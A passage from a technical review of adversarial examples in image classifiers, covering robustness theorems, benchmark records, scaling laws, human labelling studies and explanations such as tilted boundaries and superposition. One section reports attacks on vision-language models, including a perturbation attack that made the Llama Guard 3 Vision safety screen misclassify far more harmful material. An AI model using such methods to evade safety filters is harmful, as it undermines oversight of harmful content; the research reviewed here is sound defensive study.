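is enough to make it cover at least half of the cube. Expanding it by a further ε leaves out at most e^(−πε²) of the cube, so almost every point is within ε₀ + ε of the target label. For a label that covers one thirtieth of the cube, ε₀ is 1.04. It is 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth, and none of these values depends on d. If the mean squared distortion stays fixed while d grows, ε grows in proportion to √d, and the extra ε₀ becomes negligible by comparison. If the L2 budget stays fixed, the extra cost does not vanish.

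The assumption about V₀ is doubtful because photographs fill so little of the cube that accuracy on them hardly restricts how a classifier divides up the rest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the average share is one divided by the number of classes, and that an accurate classifier should give each class a reasonable part of the cube. But a classifier could label every photograph of pizza correctly while giving that label almost none of the cube's volume. If the label covered only as much as the study estimates for an average Food-30 class at 64 pixels, ε₀ would be 77, enough to reach most of the way across the cube. The theorem also relies on the density bound, which is far too high for real classes.

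The experiments are more informative. They compared the distortion that targeted and untargeted attacks needed for 90% success. The targeted attacks covered every image except those that belonged to the target class or that the model already assigned to it.

| Targeted distortion divided by untargeted | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, average over target labels | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
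| Food-30, hardest target label | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| VegSeed, average | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The ratio mostly fell as resolution increased, as the theorem suggests, but on ResynthDB it returned to slightly above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to perturbations so small that their ratios are unreliable. In practice, an attack was possible between every pair of source and target classes.

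Choosing the target label increases the L2 norm by a smaller factor, since the norm grows only with the square root of the distortion. On Food-30, an average target required 1.9 times the untargeted norm at 64 pixels and 1.6 times at 400. But the extra distance grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem's ε₀ is the same at every size. The falling ratio agrees with the theorem's prediction, but the distances do not behave as its proof describes.

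### The best results on record

In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' software page still listed the following records for CIFAR-10 at the two standard budgets. The 2020 figures come from an early copy of RobustBench.

| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy of the record holder | Robust accuracy | Best in late 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 65.9% |
| L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 80.5% |
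| Ordinary network, either budget | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |

The L2 record is from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The L-infinity record and its runner-up, at 73.1%, both date from 2024. The page omits some models on the full leaderboard, and the project has had little maintenance since early 2025, so the page may be missing better results. Stronger attacks might also lower these figures somewhat.

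Adversarial training raises robust accuracy in L2 from zero to 85% with no loss of clean accuracy. This result would already refute a theorem that errors are unavoidable for most photographs at these budgets, unless the standard attacks miss errors on a large share of images. In L-infinity, a 20-point gap remains between clean and robust accuracy, and about a quarter of the images in total are still vulnerable.

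### Would more scale be enough?

The L-infinity record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who set out to learn whether the remaining gap was just a matter of scale. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from several image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that combines clean and attacked images:

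loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as networks grow and the second as training sets grow. The last term, E, remains however large both become. In one version of the formula, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones.

The formula correctly predicted the loss for two image generators that were not used to fit it. According to the formula, earlier record-holding networks were too large for their training sets. A network less than a third the size of one previous record holder, trained with the same computing budget, reached 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. A much longer run produced the 73.7% record.

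Extrapolating the formula to unlimited computing and perfect artificial images gives a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to it would require roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computing used for Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. They estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

This ceiling is much weaker than an impossibility theorem because it depends on a constant fitted to small runs and extrapolated over many orders of magnitude, and on a further conversion from loss to accuracy. All the networks were WideResNets trained with the same adversarial training method. Two versions of the formula gave values for E of 0.48 and 0.52. Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that perfect robustness is impossible therefore needs other support, which they sought in tests with people.

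### The images that defeated the record holder

The standard attacks fooled the research team's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, labelled the perturbed versions and rated their confidence in each label as high or low. The three team members then labelled the clean versions, and each did at least 21% worse on the perturbed images.

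On average, the people correctly classified 64% of the images that had fooled the network. Assuming they would also classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.5%. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the images that had fooled the network, which gives 85.3% on the same assumption.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted a perturbed image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 images invalid because the original label no longer seemed to fit. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, and the rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the estimated human score to 96.5%.

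The human figure of 90.5% is very close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take each as support for the other. The agreement could easily be a coincidence. The attack was aimed at a network, so people might do worse against an attack aimed at them. A different network would also have produced different perturbed images and so a different human score. The team acknowledges that the sample was small, with three colleagues judging tiny pictures.

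Even so, the images challenge the assumption that no perturbation within 8/255 changes the true label. If about 7% of test images can lose their label within the budget, a perfect classifier would fail on some of them under the corrupted-instance definition. Dataset distances gave no hint of this, since the smallest one for CIFAR-10 test images, 0.220, is seven times the budget. For pictures that a perturbation of 0.031 turned into another animal in people's eyes, the human-label distance is at most a seventh of the dataset distance. (A few of these may be pictures that people would have mislabelled anyway.)

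However, invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures. The other 1,902 images were still recognisable by the study's own test, so a better classifier could gain about 19 points of robust accuracy. No model in the May 2026 list has gained any of these points since 2024.

### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. They learn from far more images than CIFAR-10 networks do, so one might expect them to be more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used PGD to attack two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about everyday photographs. Their L-infinity budgets ranged from one that allowed only barely visible changes to one that set no limit.

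| Share of questions answered correctly | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

Both models score far higher at 8/255 than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which gets nothing right, but other results in the table give reasons to doubt that they are so much more robust. Any perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so a thorough attack can't do worse with the larger budget, yet Llama's score was higher at 128/255. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain some of the rise. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly.

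The attack was weak, with only 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. The scoring was also generous, since an answer counted as correct if it contained any of the human answers or was part of one. A model can also guess some answers from the question alone. Llama's score fell less, which Fox and colleagues suggest may mean it is the more robust model. But its score without an attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, probably because of the set-up, so it had less room to fall.

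Stronger attacks have done more damage at small budgets. Fox and colleagues summarise several, including one by Schlarmann and Hein (2023) that could control the captions of OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, with changes of 1/255. They also cite Meta's own test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens conversations about images for harmful content. A PGD attack at 8/255 raised the share of harmful material it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

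In a 2024 study that Fox and colleagues describe, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several open vision-language models and found that neither a higher input resolution nor a larger language model made them more robust. Adding context and task instructions to the prompt helped slightly in some settings.

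## Explanations that place the cause in training and architecture

The dataset measurements suggest, but cannot prove, that real image classes lie far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist. If they do, something else must explain why ordinary training produces fragile ones. One group of explanations places the cause in what networks compute and how people train them. These results are narrower than the theorems about every classifier, since some cover only linear classifiers and others only networks with random weights or a single training method. But several apply even to well-separated classes, where robustness is possible.

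### The linear argument

The oldest of these explanations comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of an image by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether this score is above or below a threshold. If an attacker may change every coordinate by at most ε, the score can move by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

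which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The attacker achieves this by raising coordinates with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. If the weights have an average absolute size of m, the score moves by ε × m × d. At a budget of 8/255, that is 96m for a CIFAR-10 image and 4,722m for a 224 by 224 colour image. The budget per coordinate stays the same, but many tiny changes add up to a large one. The paper concludes that a linear model needs only enough dimensions to have adversarial examples, and that deep networks have them because they behave almost linearly.

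Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the dimension d. Suppose that all weights have the same absolute size m and that the average images of two classes differ by 2g in every coordinate, in the direction that favours the correct class. A typical image's score is then g × m × d from the threshold. An attack that changes each coordinate by ε moves the score by ε × m × d, so it succeeds if ε is greater than g, whatever the value of d. This agrees with their experiment on enlarged digits, where the change needed to fool the classifier looked equally strong at both sizes.

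Both calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about the signal. In static, the fluctuations of independent pixels largely cancel, so the mean-brightness rule's scores grow only as √d and the attack's effect outgrows them. If additional pixels carry as much information about the class as the original ones, the higher resolution doesn't help the attack.

Tanay and Griffin also built a task in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey, a change with an L2 norm of about 35. A person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

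The distance between the classes' average images limits how robust a linear classifier can be. If the classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average L2 distance from an image to the decision boundary is at most half the distance between those averages. For the four-pixel version of the line task in the 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, this limit is 0.1.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for the task. They derive a separate limit for quadratic classifiers, which depends on how much the classes differ in the average products of pairs of coordinates. For many datasets this difference is much larger. Both limits hold regardless of the training method, but each applies only to its own family of classifiers.

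The linear argument also doesn't explain why adversarial perturbations look different for linear classifiers and deep networks. The perturbation that makes a linear classifier mistake 3s for 7s is easy to see and looks roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. The perturbations that fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, are invisible and look like noise.

### Tilted boundaries

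Szegedy and colleagues originally suggested that errors might lie in tiny pockets scattered throughout the image space. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, though a random draw practically never hits one. A classifier that was wrong only on such a set would pass any random test. But the analogy doesn't explain why training would create the pockets.

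Tanay and Griffin propose a simpler explanation that applies even to flat boundaries. They assume that real images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A boundary can separate the classes well on this surface but tilt so far toward it that the boundary passes close to the images, just off the surface.

For example, suppose images have two coordinates, u and v. u is about −1 for one class and +1 for the other, while v stays close to 0 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The boundary u = 0 separates the classes and is about 1 away from a typical image. The boundary u + 100v = 0 also separates them, because 100v is rarely larger than 0.3 in real images. But this second boundary is only about 0.01 from a typical image, so an attacker can cross it with a small change in v that hardly ever occurs naturally.

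They measure the tilt by the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. In experiments with linear support vector machines, the tilt was controlled by the amount of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Strong regularisation brought the boundary close to the nearest-centroid boundary, but when regularisation was weak, the classifier overfit the training data by tilting, which created strong adversarial examples.

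Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so applying it to deep networks is an analogy. The analogy is plausible because photographs vary very little in most directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that classes occupy small volumes, so a network's training images barely constrain its decision boundary in many directions.

### Why noise tests miss a close boundary

Random noise rarely points towards the decision boundary, so a network can classify noisy images correctly even when the boundary is very close to the original images. For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues proved that the random noise needed to change the label is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

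For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the best attack mentioned earlier found a median distance to the boundary of 0.10. If the boundary is roughly flat near the image, random noise would need an L2 norm of about 2.4 to change 1% of the labels. That is 11 grey levels per coordinate, compared with less than half a grey level for the attack.

The factor of order √d holds for every linear classifier, regardless of training, but only approximately for networks. Because it is a ratio, it does not explain why the boundary is close.

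### Networks with random weights

Architecture alone can put the decision boundary close to every image. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied untrained ReLU networks with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Each neuron in a ReLU network outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The sign of a single final output determines the class.

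They prove that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, a small perturbation changes the sign of the output for nearly every choice of weights. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the perturbation's L2 length is the norm of the image divided by √d. This equals the root-mean-square value of the image's coordinates, which is about 0.5 for a photograph at any resolution. An ordinary gradient search with small enough steps finds the perturbation.

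With a single layer, the calculation is short. If the weights have a variance of 1/d, their L2 norm is about 1 and the score is typically about the image's norm divided by √d. Dividing the score by the norm of the weights gives the distance to the boundary. For deeper networks, scale the image to a norm of √d. The proof then has three steps:

1. The final output is usually close to 1 in size, and almost never more than about √(ln d).
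2. A wide random layer feeding a narrow one can move the narrow layer's values in every direction, even when many of the neurons in between are switched off. The output therefore keeps a slope of at least some constant everywhere near the image.
3. Following that slope for a distance of order √(ln d) changes the output by more than its own size, so the sign flips.

The result holds for any distribution of images, including classes that are far apart. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) removes the requirement that layers shrink sharply. It covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomially related widths, and attributes their fragility to the fact that they are very close to linear. It also reports that Bubeck and colleagues had proved the same for general two-layer networks and found experimental evidence in deeper ones.

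A random network's labels are unrelated to what an image shows, so these theorems concern changes of prediction rather than errors. They imply that robust networks are rare among all possible settings of the weights, but training could still find one. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks of 2 to 8 layers that separated even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the digits to a norm of 28 and, for most of 1,000 examples, found an adversarial perturbation with a norm of a few units. Their theorem predicts perturbations of this size for random weights, but it assumes that layers narrow with depth, whereas the hidden layers in the test all had 100 neurons.

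### When training passes over a robust network

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, found a case in which training does not produce a robust network even though one exists with the same architecture. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions, with cluster centres that have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal to one another. All points in a cluster share the same positive or negative label.

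A robust two-layer ReLU network for this task has one neuron per cluster. Each neuron responds to its cluster's direction, and a negative offset switches it off for points from other clusters. Only one neuron is active near any typical point, so an attacker has only one direction to exploit. Frei and colleagues prove that, for nearly every point, a perturbation must be larger than √d/8 to change the network's answer.

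A simpler rule adds the directions of all positive clusters and subtracts those of all negative ones. It also classifies nearly every point correctly, but an attacker can move a point a little in all k directions at once, so an L2 perturbation of about √(d/k) is enough to change its classification.

For example, 300 tight clusters with perpendicular centres in 150,528 dimensions satisfy the theorem's conditions. Each centre has a norm of 388 and is 549 from every other centre. The robust network's answer changes at a distance of 194 from a centre, while the less robust rule's answer changes at 22.

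Training favours something like the rule that needs smaller weights. Earlier work analysed gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, under two standard loss functions. It found that once such a network fits its training data well enough, its weights settle into a pattern that satisfies the first-order conditions for classifying every training point with a fixed margin while keeping the sum of squared weights as small as possible. In the example, two ReLU neurons can compute the smaller-weight rule with a sum of squared weights thousands of times smaller than the robust network's, by a rough calculation. Most of the robust network's sum comes from the offsets that keep its neurons switched off.

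Frei and colleagues prove that every network satisfying these conditions is accurate on new data but fragile. If each label covers a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the predicted label of nearly every point. Apart from its sign, the perturbation is the same for all points and for all networks that training could reach. In practice, too, one perturbation can fool a network on many images, and it often fools other networks.

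Making the network wider does not help, because the theorem holds for any width. Switching to a different learning method, the nearest-neighbour rule, does help if the clusters are tight. The rule is then as accurate as the network on new points, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d.

The theorem therefore applies to one architecture under one training method, with no defence against attacks. Photographs do not form neat perpendicular clusters, and the gap between the two networks is large only when there are many clusters. Still, the theorem proves that good accuracy and wide separation between classes do not guarantee that ordinary training will produce a robust network. Adversarial training's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the training method matters a lot.

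### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network may also be too small to be robust. According to Frei and colleagues' summary of a 2021 result by Bubeck and Sellke, a model with few parameters cannot fit its training data exactly and still have a small Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of L2 distance. A small L makes sudden changes of label impossible.

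The law says that L must be at least about √(nd/p), where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. It applies to concentrated data, scaled to a norm of about 1, with labels that are partly random. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Concentration keeps nearly all of its outputs within about L/√d of their average, so the probability that it matches n partly random labels is about e^(−nd/L²).
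2. A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions.
3. One of these functions is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

About n parameters are enough to fit the labels of n training images with d pixel values each, but a smooth fit needs about nd. For the CIFAR-10 training set, these numbers are 50,000 and 154 million. The nearest-neighbour rule is consistent with this, since it stores all 154 million pixel values and is robust on its training images.

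The law covers every model with p parameters of moderate size, whether or not it is a neural network and however it is trained. It applies less well to photographs, which are far less concentrated than it assumes, so the factor d should probably be much smaller for them. The law also doesn't apply to a model that leaves the random part of the labels unfitted, since a simple smooth rule may need few parameters. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness, as the theorem about clustered data shows.

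### How many examples robust learning needs

A learner can have enough data for accuracy but not for robustness. For example, two equally common classes of images might have 3,072 coordinates per image. Every coordinate averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, in arbitrary units, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. A simple learner flips the signs of the training images from the second class, averages all the training images, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker may change each coordinate by 0.5.

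| Training images | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With one training image, the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on clean images, because the errors in thousands of weights largely cancel out. But the attacker benefits from the absolute size of every weight, including the wrong ones. A classifier with equal weights would make almost no errors at this budget, so robustness is possible and the learner only needs more data. If the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one image remains enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows in proportion to √d.

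Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for data of this kind, every learning method needs extra training examples to be robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that this extra requirement disappears when the comparison uses the worst case over all data distributions.

Their result applies to any family of two-class classifiers with a finite VC dimension v, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. If some member of the family is perfectly robust on the data, a learner needs on the order of v/q examples, plus a term for the desired level of confidence, to get the robust error rate down to q. The same formula holds for ordinary learning, and it does not depend on which perturbations the attacker may use. Earlier bounds could be exponentially larger in v.

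The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers with 3,072 weights, v is 3,072, so the worst-case formula gives about 300,000 examples for an error rate of 1%, up to a constant. The learner in the table needed one example for accuracy and ten for robustness. On easy data, ordinary learning can need far fewer examples than the worst case, but robust learning doesn't always get the same reduction.

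Hanneke and Shaeiri also describe a method that achieves the optimal rate. It draws random subsets of the training data, including each example with probability one half. For each subset, it finds the classifier in the family with the fewest errors under attack, then combines these classifiers by vote. Each classifier is correct on all allowed perturbations of the examples in its subset, so it can be wrong only around examples left out of that subset. The exact method uses every possible subset of the training set, so it is useful for proofs but impractical to run.

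Voting matters because it can produce a classifier outside the original family. Earlier work by Hanneke and others found a family with a VC dimension of 1 for which ordinary learning is easy, but no method that must choose its classifier from the family can learn robustly. An idealised form of adversarial training has this restriction, so in such a case it fails because of the method rather than the data or the attacker.

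More data cannot remove every cost. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compare robust error with the lowest error rate possible on clean images. They assume that the probability of a label changes smoothly across the image cube, and that images can occur anywhere in the cube. The excess error then has two parts. In one simple case within their framework, these are of order

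n^(−1.5/(d + 2)) and ε^0.75,

where ε is the L2 budget. The first part shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. The second remains even for a learner who knows the distribution exactly, because wherever the best label changes, a classifier must either ignore the change and make ordinary errors or follow it and leave nearby images open to attack.

For images the size of CIFAR-10's, halving the first part would take more than 10^616 times as many examples. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough for learning to classify images, and real networks must rely on much more structure to succeed. The second part applies to every classifier, but only for the worst distribution that meets the assumptions. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, there is no boundary among the images for an attacker to exploit, and the second part disappears.

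### Features that share dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. Researchers who study networks' inner workings often describe a layer's activity as a sum of features, such as "has fur" or "is round", each with its own direction. In superposition, a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. Superposition works well as long as few features are active at once.

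Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each as a direction of length 1, with the directions spread as evenly as possible. An attacker who changes every feature slightly, choosing the most harmful sign and size for each, can shift the reading of a single feature by √5 (about 2.2) times the L2 size of the combined change. With 100 dimensions, the factor would be 1. In general, it is the square root of the number of features per dimension.

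*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found this link in small artificial networks, where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether each causes the other. Their networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct them. Such networks use more superposition when each feature appears less often, so the researchers trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. They attacked each one with a budget of 10% of the average input norm.

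Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced that number. Features overlapped about twice as much in an ordinary network as in a robust one. Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which complicates the first comparison, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

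In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial classification task in which each input coordinate is evidence for one class and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. This let them recompute the true label after every attack and count only the cases where the network was wrong. The networks had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

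The overlaps between class directions predict the best attack, and the attacks found by a standard search were nearly parallel to that prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at every budget tested produced no adversarial examples. In that case the network can learn the true rule, which makes no errors. A narrower layer prevents this and leaves some errors, as the error-region theorems require.

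The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how the scores of classes not involved in the attack changed, and compared those changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps.

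| Dimensions per class in the narrow layer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correlation with prediction | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, correlation with prediction | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | 59% | 79% | 87% | 89% |

The correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not how easy they are. It is high when the layer is very narrow, but such a narrow layer also makes the CIFAR-10 network much less accurate. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the pattern almost disappears, although attacks still succeed. Overlap between class directions in the last layer therefore cannot be the main reason that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile, though superposition in earlier layers might contribute. Strong weight decay, a common form of regularisation, can bring the pattern back without a narrow layer because it makes the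 network use fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-size network. Gorton and Lewis instead compared ImageNet ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks with different L2 budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features, and found lower reconstruction errors for the more robust models. They interpret this as less superposition, but robust networks may respond less to fine detail, which would also make their activity easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the ordinary network, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while a one-step attack barely raised the number.

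If superposition is a major cause, a network of a given size has to drop some of its features to become robust. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied which features are dropped. Elimadi started from a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can destroy. In an artificial dataset with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones at every sparsity tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsities.

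The set-up nearly guaranteed the result. The attack budget was around 1, by a rough calculation, while a weak feature could not exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwrite it. The features of real images are not already sorted into strong and weak, and Elimadi leaves tests on real networks to future work.

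## What people see within the same budgets

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if no perturbation within the budget changes what people see in the picture. If one does, a classifier that keeps its original answer is counted as robust even though that answer is now wrong. Whether a budget is too large therefore depends on the human-label distance. Researchers have investigated this distance by showing people altered pictures.

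### Too sensitive or too invariant

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two failures. A classifier is too sensitive if its label changes when people's labels don't, and too invariant if its label stays the same when people's labels change. They use a photograph of a goldfinch to show how a norm budget trades one failure for the other. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that they describe as imperceptible. A classifier that is robust to every perturbation up to a norm of 20 must label the pineapple a goldfinch. If it is robust only up to 18, it can label the pineapple correctly, but it may also misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

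The general argument starts from any image x. Let x₂ be the nearest image that people put in a different class, at the human-label distance ε\*. The norm is misaligned with people's labels if some image x₁ has the same label as x but lies further away than x₂. Photographs offer many such pairs, since shifting a busy picture by a few pixels moves it a long way in L2 without changing its content. A classifier's budget then falls on one side of ε\* or the other:

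- If the classifier keeps its answer throughout a budget larger than ε\*, it gives x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.
- If it keeps its answer only up to ε\* or less, x₁ lies outside the protected region and the classifier may get it wrong.

The first failure is certain, but the second is only possible. A perfect classifier makes neither mistake, because its answer changes exactly where the label does, and that distance differs between images. The argument therefore doesn't rule out good classifiers, but it shows that a norm budget alone can't define good behaviour. It also shows that robustness beyond the distance at which people would relabel an image makes a classifier worse on that image.

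### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, the one dataset for which researchers had trained networks to withstand large budgets. For each of 100 test digits, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes to find a close match, then moved the test digit towards the match as far as an L-infinity budget allowed. A second version copied only the strokes that mattered, changing about 25 pixels. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

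Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new label.

| Change allowed | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | Program | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | Program | 37% |
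| L-infinity 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The MNIST training set contains no conflicts at a budget of 0.3, yet people gave a different label to about a quarter of the digits hand-edited within that budget. For those digits, the human-label distance is at most 0.3, about 40% of the smallest distance between classes in the dataset.

Networks built to withstand such budgets often keep the old label. An undefended network agreed with the new label on 33% of the digits that people relabelled at 0.3, while a network adversarially trained for that budget never did, even though its robust accuracy on the standard test is 92%. This comparison used only about 21 digits, but the pattern was the same on a larger set of digits relabelled after 25-pixel changes. The undefended network agreed with people on 80% of those, and five defended networks agreed on 27% to 58%.

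One model was mathematically certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but the guarantee relies on the correct label staying the same within the budget, which is often not the case at 0.4.

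A network can learn to be this invariant and still score well on ordinary MNIST digits because those digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white, so the training set contains nothing like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels above one half is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under perturbations within a budget of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

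They also construct a task in which one coordinate, always +½ or −½, determines the true label, while a second coordinate, +1 or −1, usually agrees with that label in the training data. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate withstands an L-infinity budget of 0.99. An attacker with a budget of just over 0.5 can change the true label by altering the first coordinate, without changing the classifier's answer.

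Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made excessive invariance harder for networks to learn and made them agree more with people. Networks trained this way to resist changes within large budgets still agreed with people less than an undefended network did.

The MNIST budgets are very large compared with those used for photographs, since 0.3 is 77 grey levels, so Tramèr and colleagues cite other studies of natural images. Co and colleagues found that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues reliably fooled human labellers with changes of 25/255, and Tsipras and colleagues used 32/255 to move pictures from one class towards another.

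### Photographs steered into another category

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how people respond to such changes in large photographs (224 by 224 pixels) from nine familiar categories, including dog, bird and crab. For each picture, they used projected gradient descent to search for a perturbation that would make a network classify it either incorrectly or as a chosen category. The L2 budgets for these perturbations ranged from 0.1 to 50. The networks were four ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The search did not use human responses.

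The researchers recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories. Some trials showed only a circle or a triangle, which let the researchers estimate how often each person clicked at random and correct for it.

Perturbations of norm 30 made using the network trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. At the same budgets, perturbations made using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph from the target category. The results hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing doesn't explain them.

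The next table compares these norms with the usual budgets for a picture of this size. The third column gives the root-mean-square change per coordinate.

| 224 × 224 colour photograph | L2 norm | Grey levels | Share of typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget used as an example earlier | 3 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Same distortion as the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3% |
| Largest perturbation within L-infinity 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 | 5% |
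| Steering towards a chosen category passes 10% | 9 | 5.9 | 7% |
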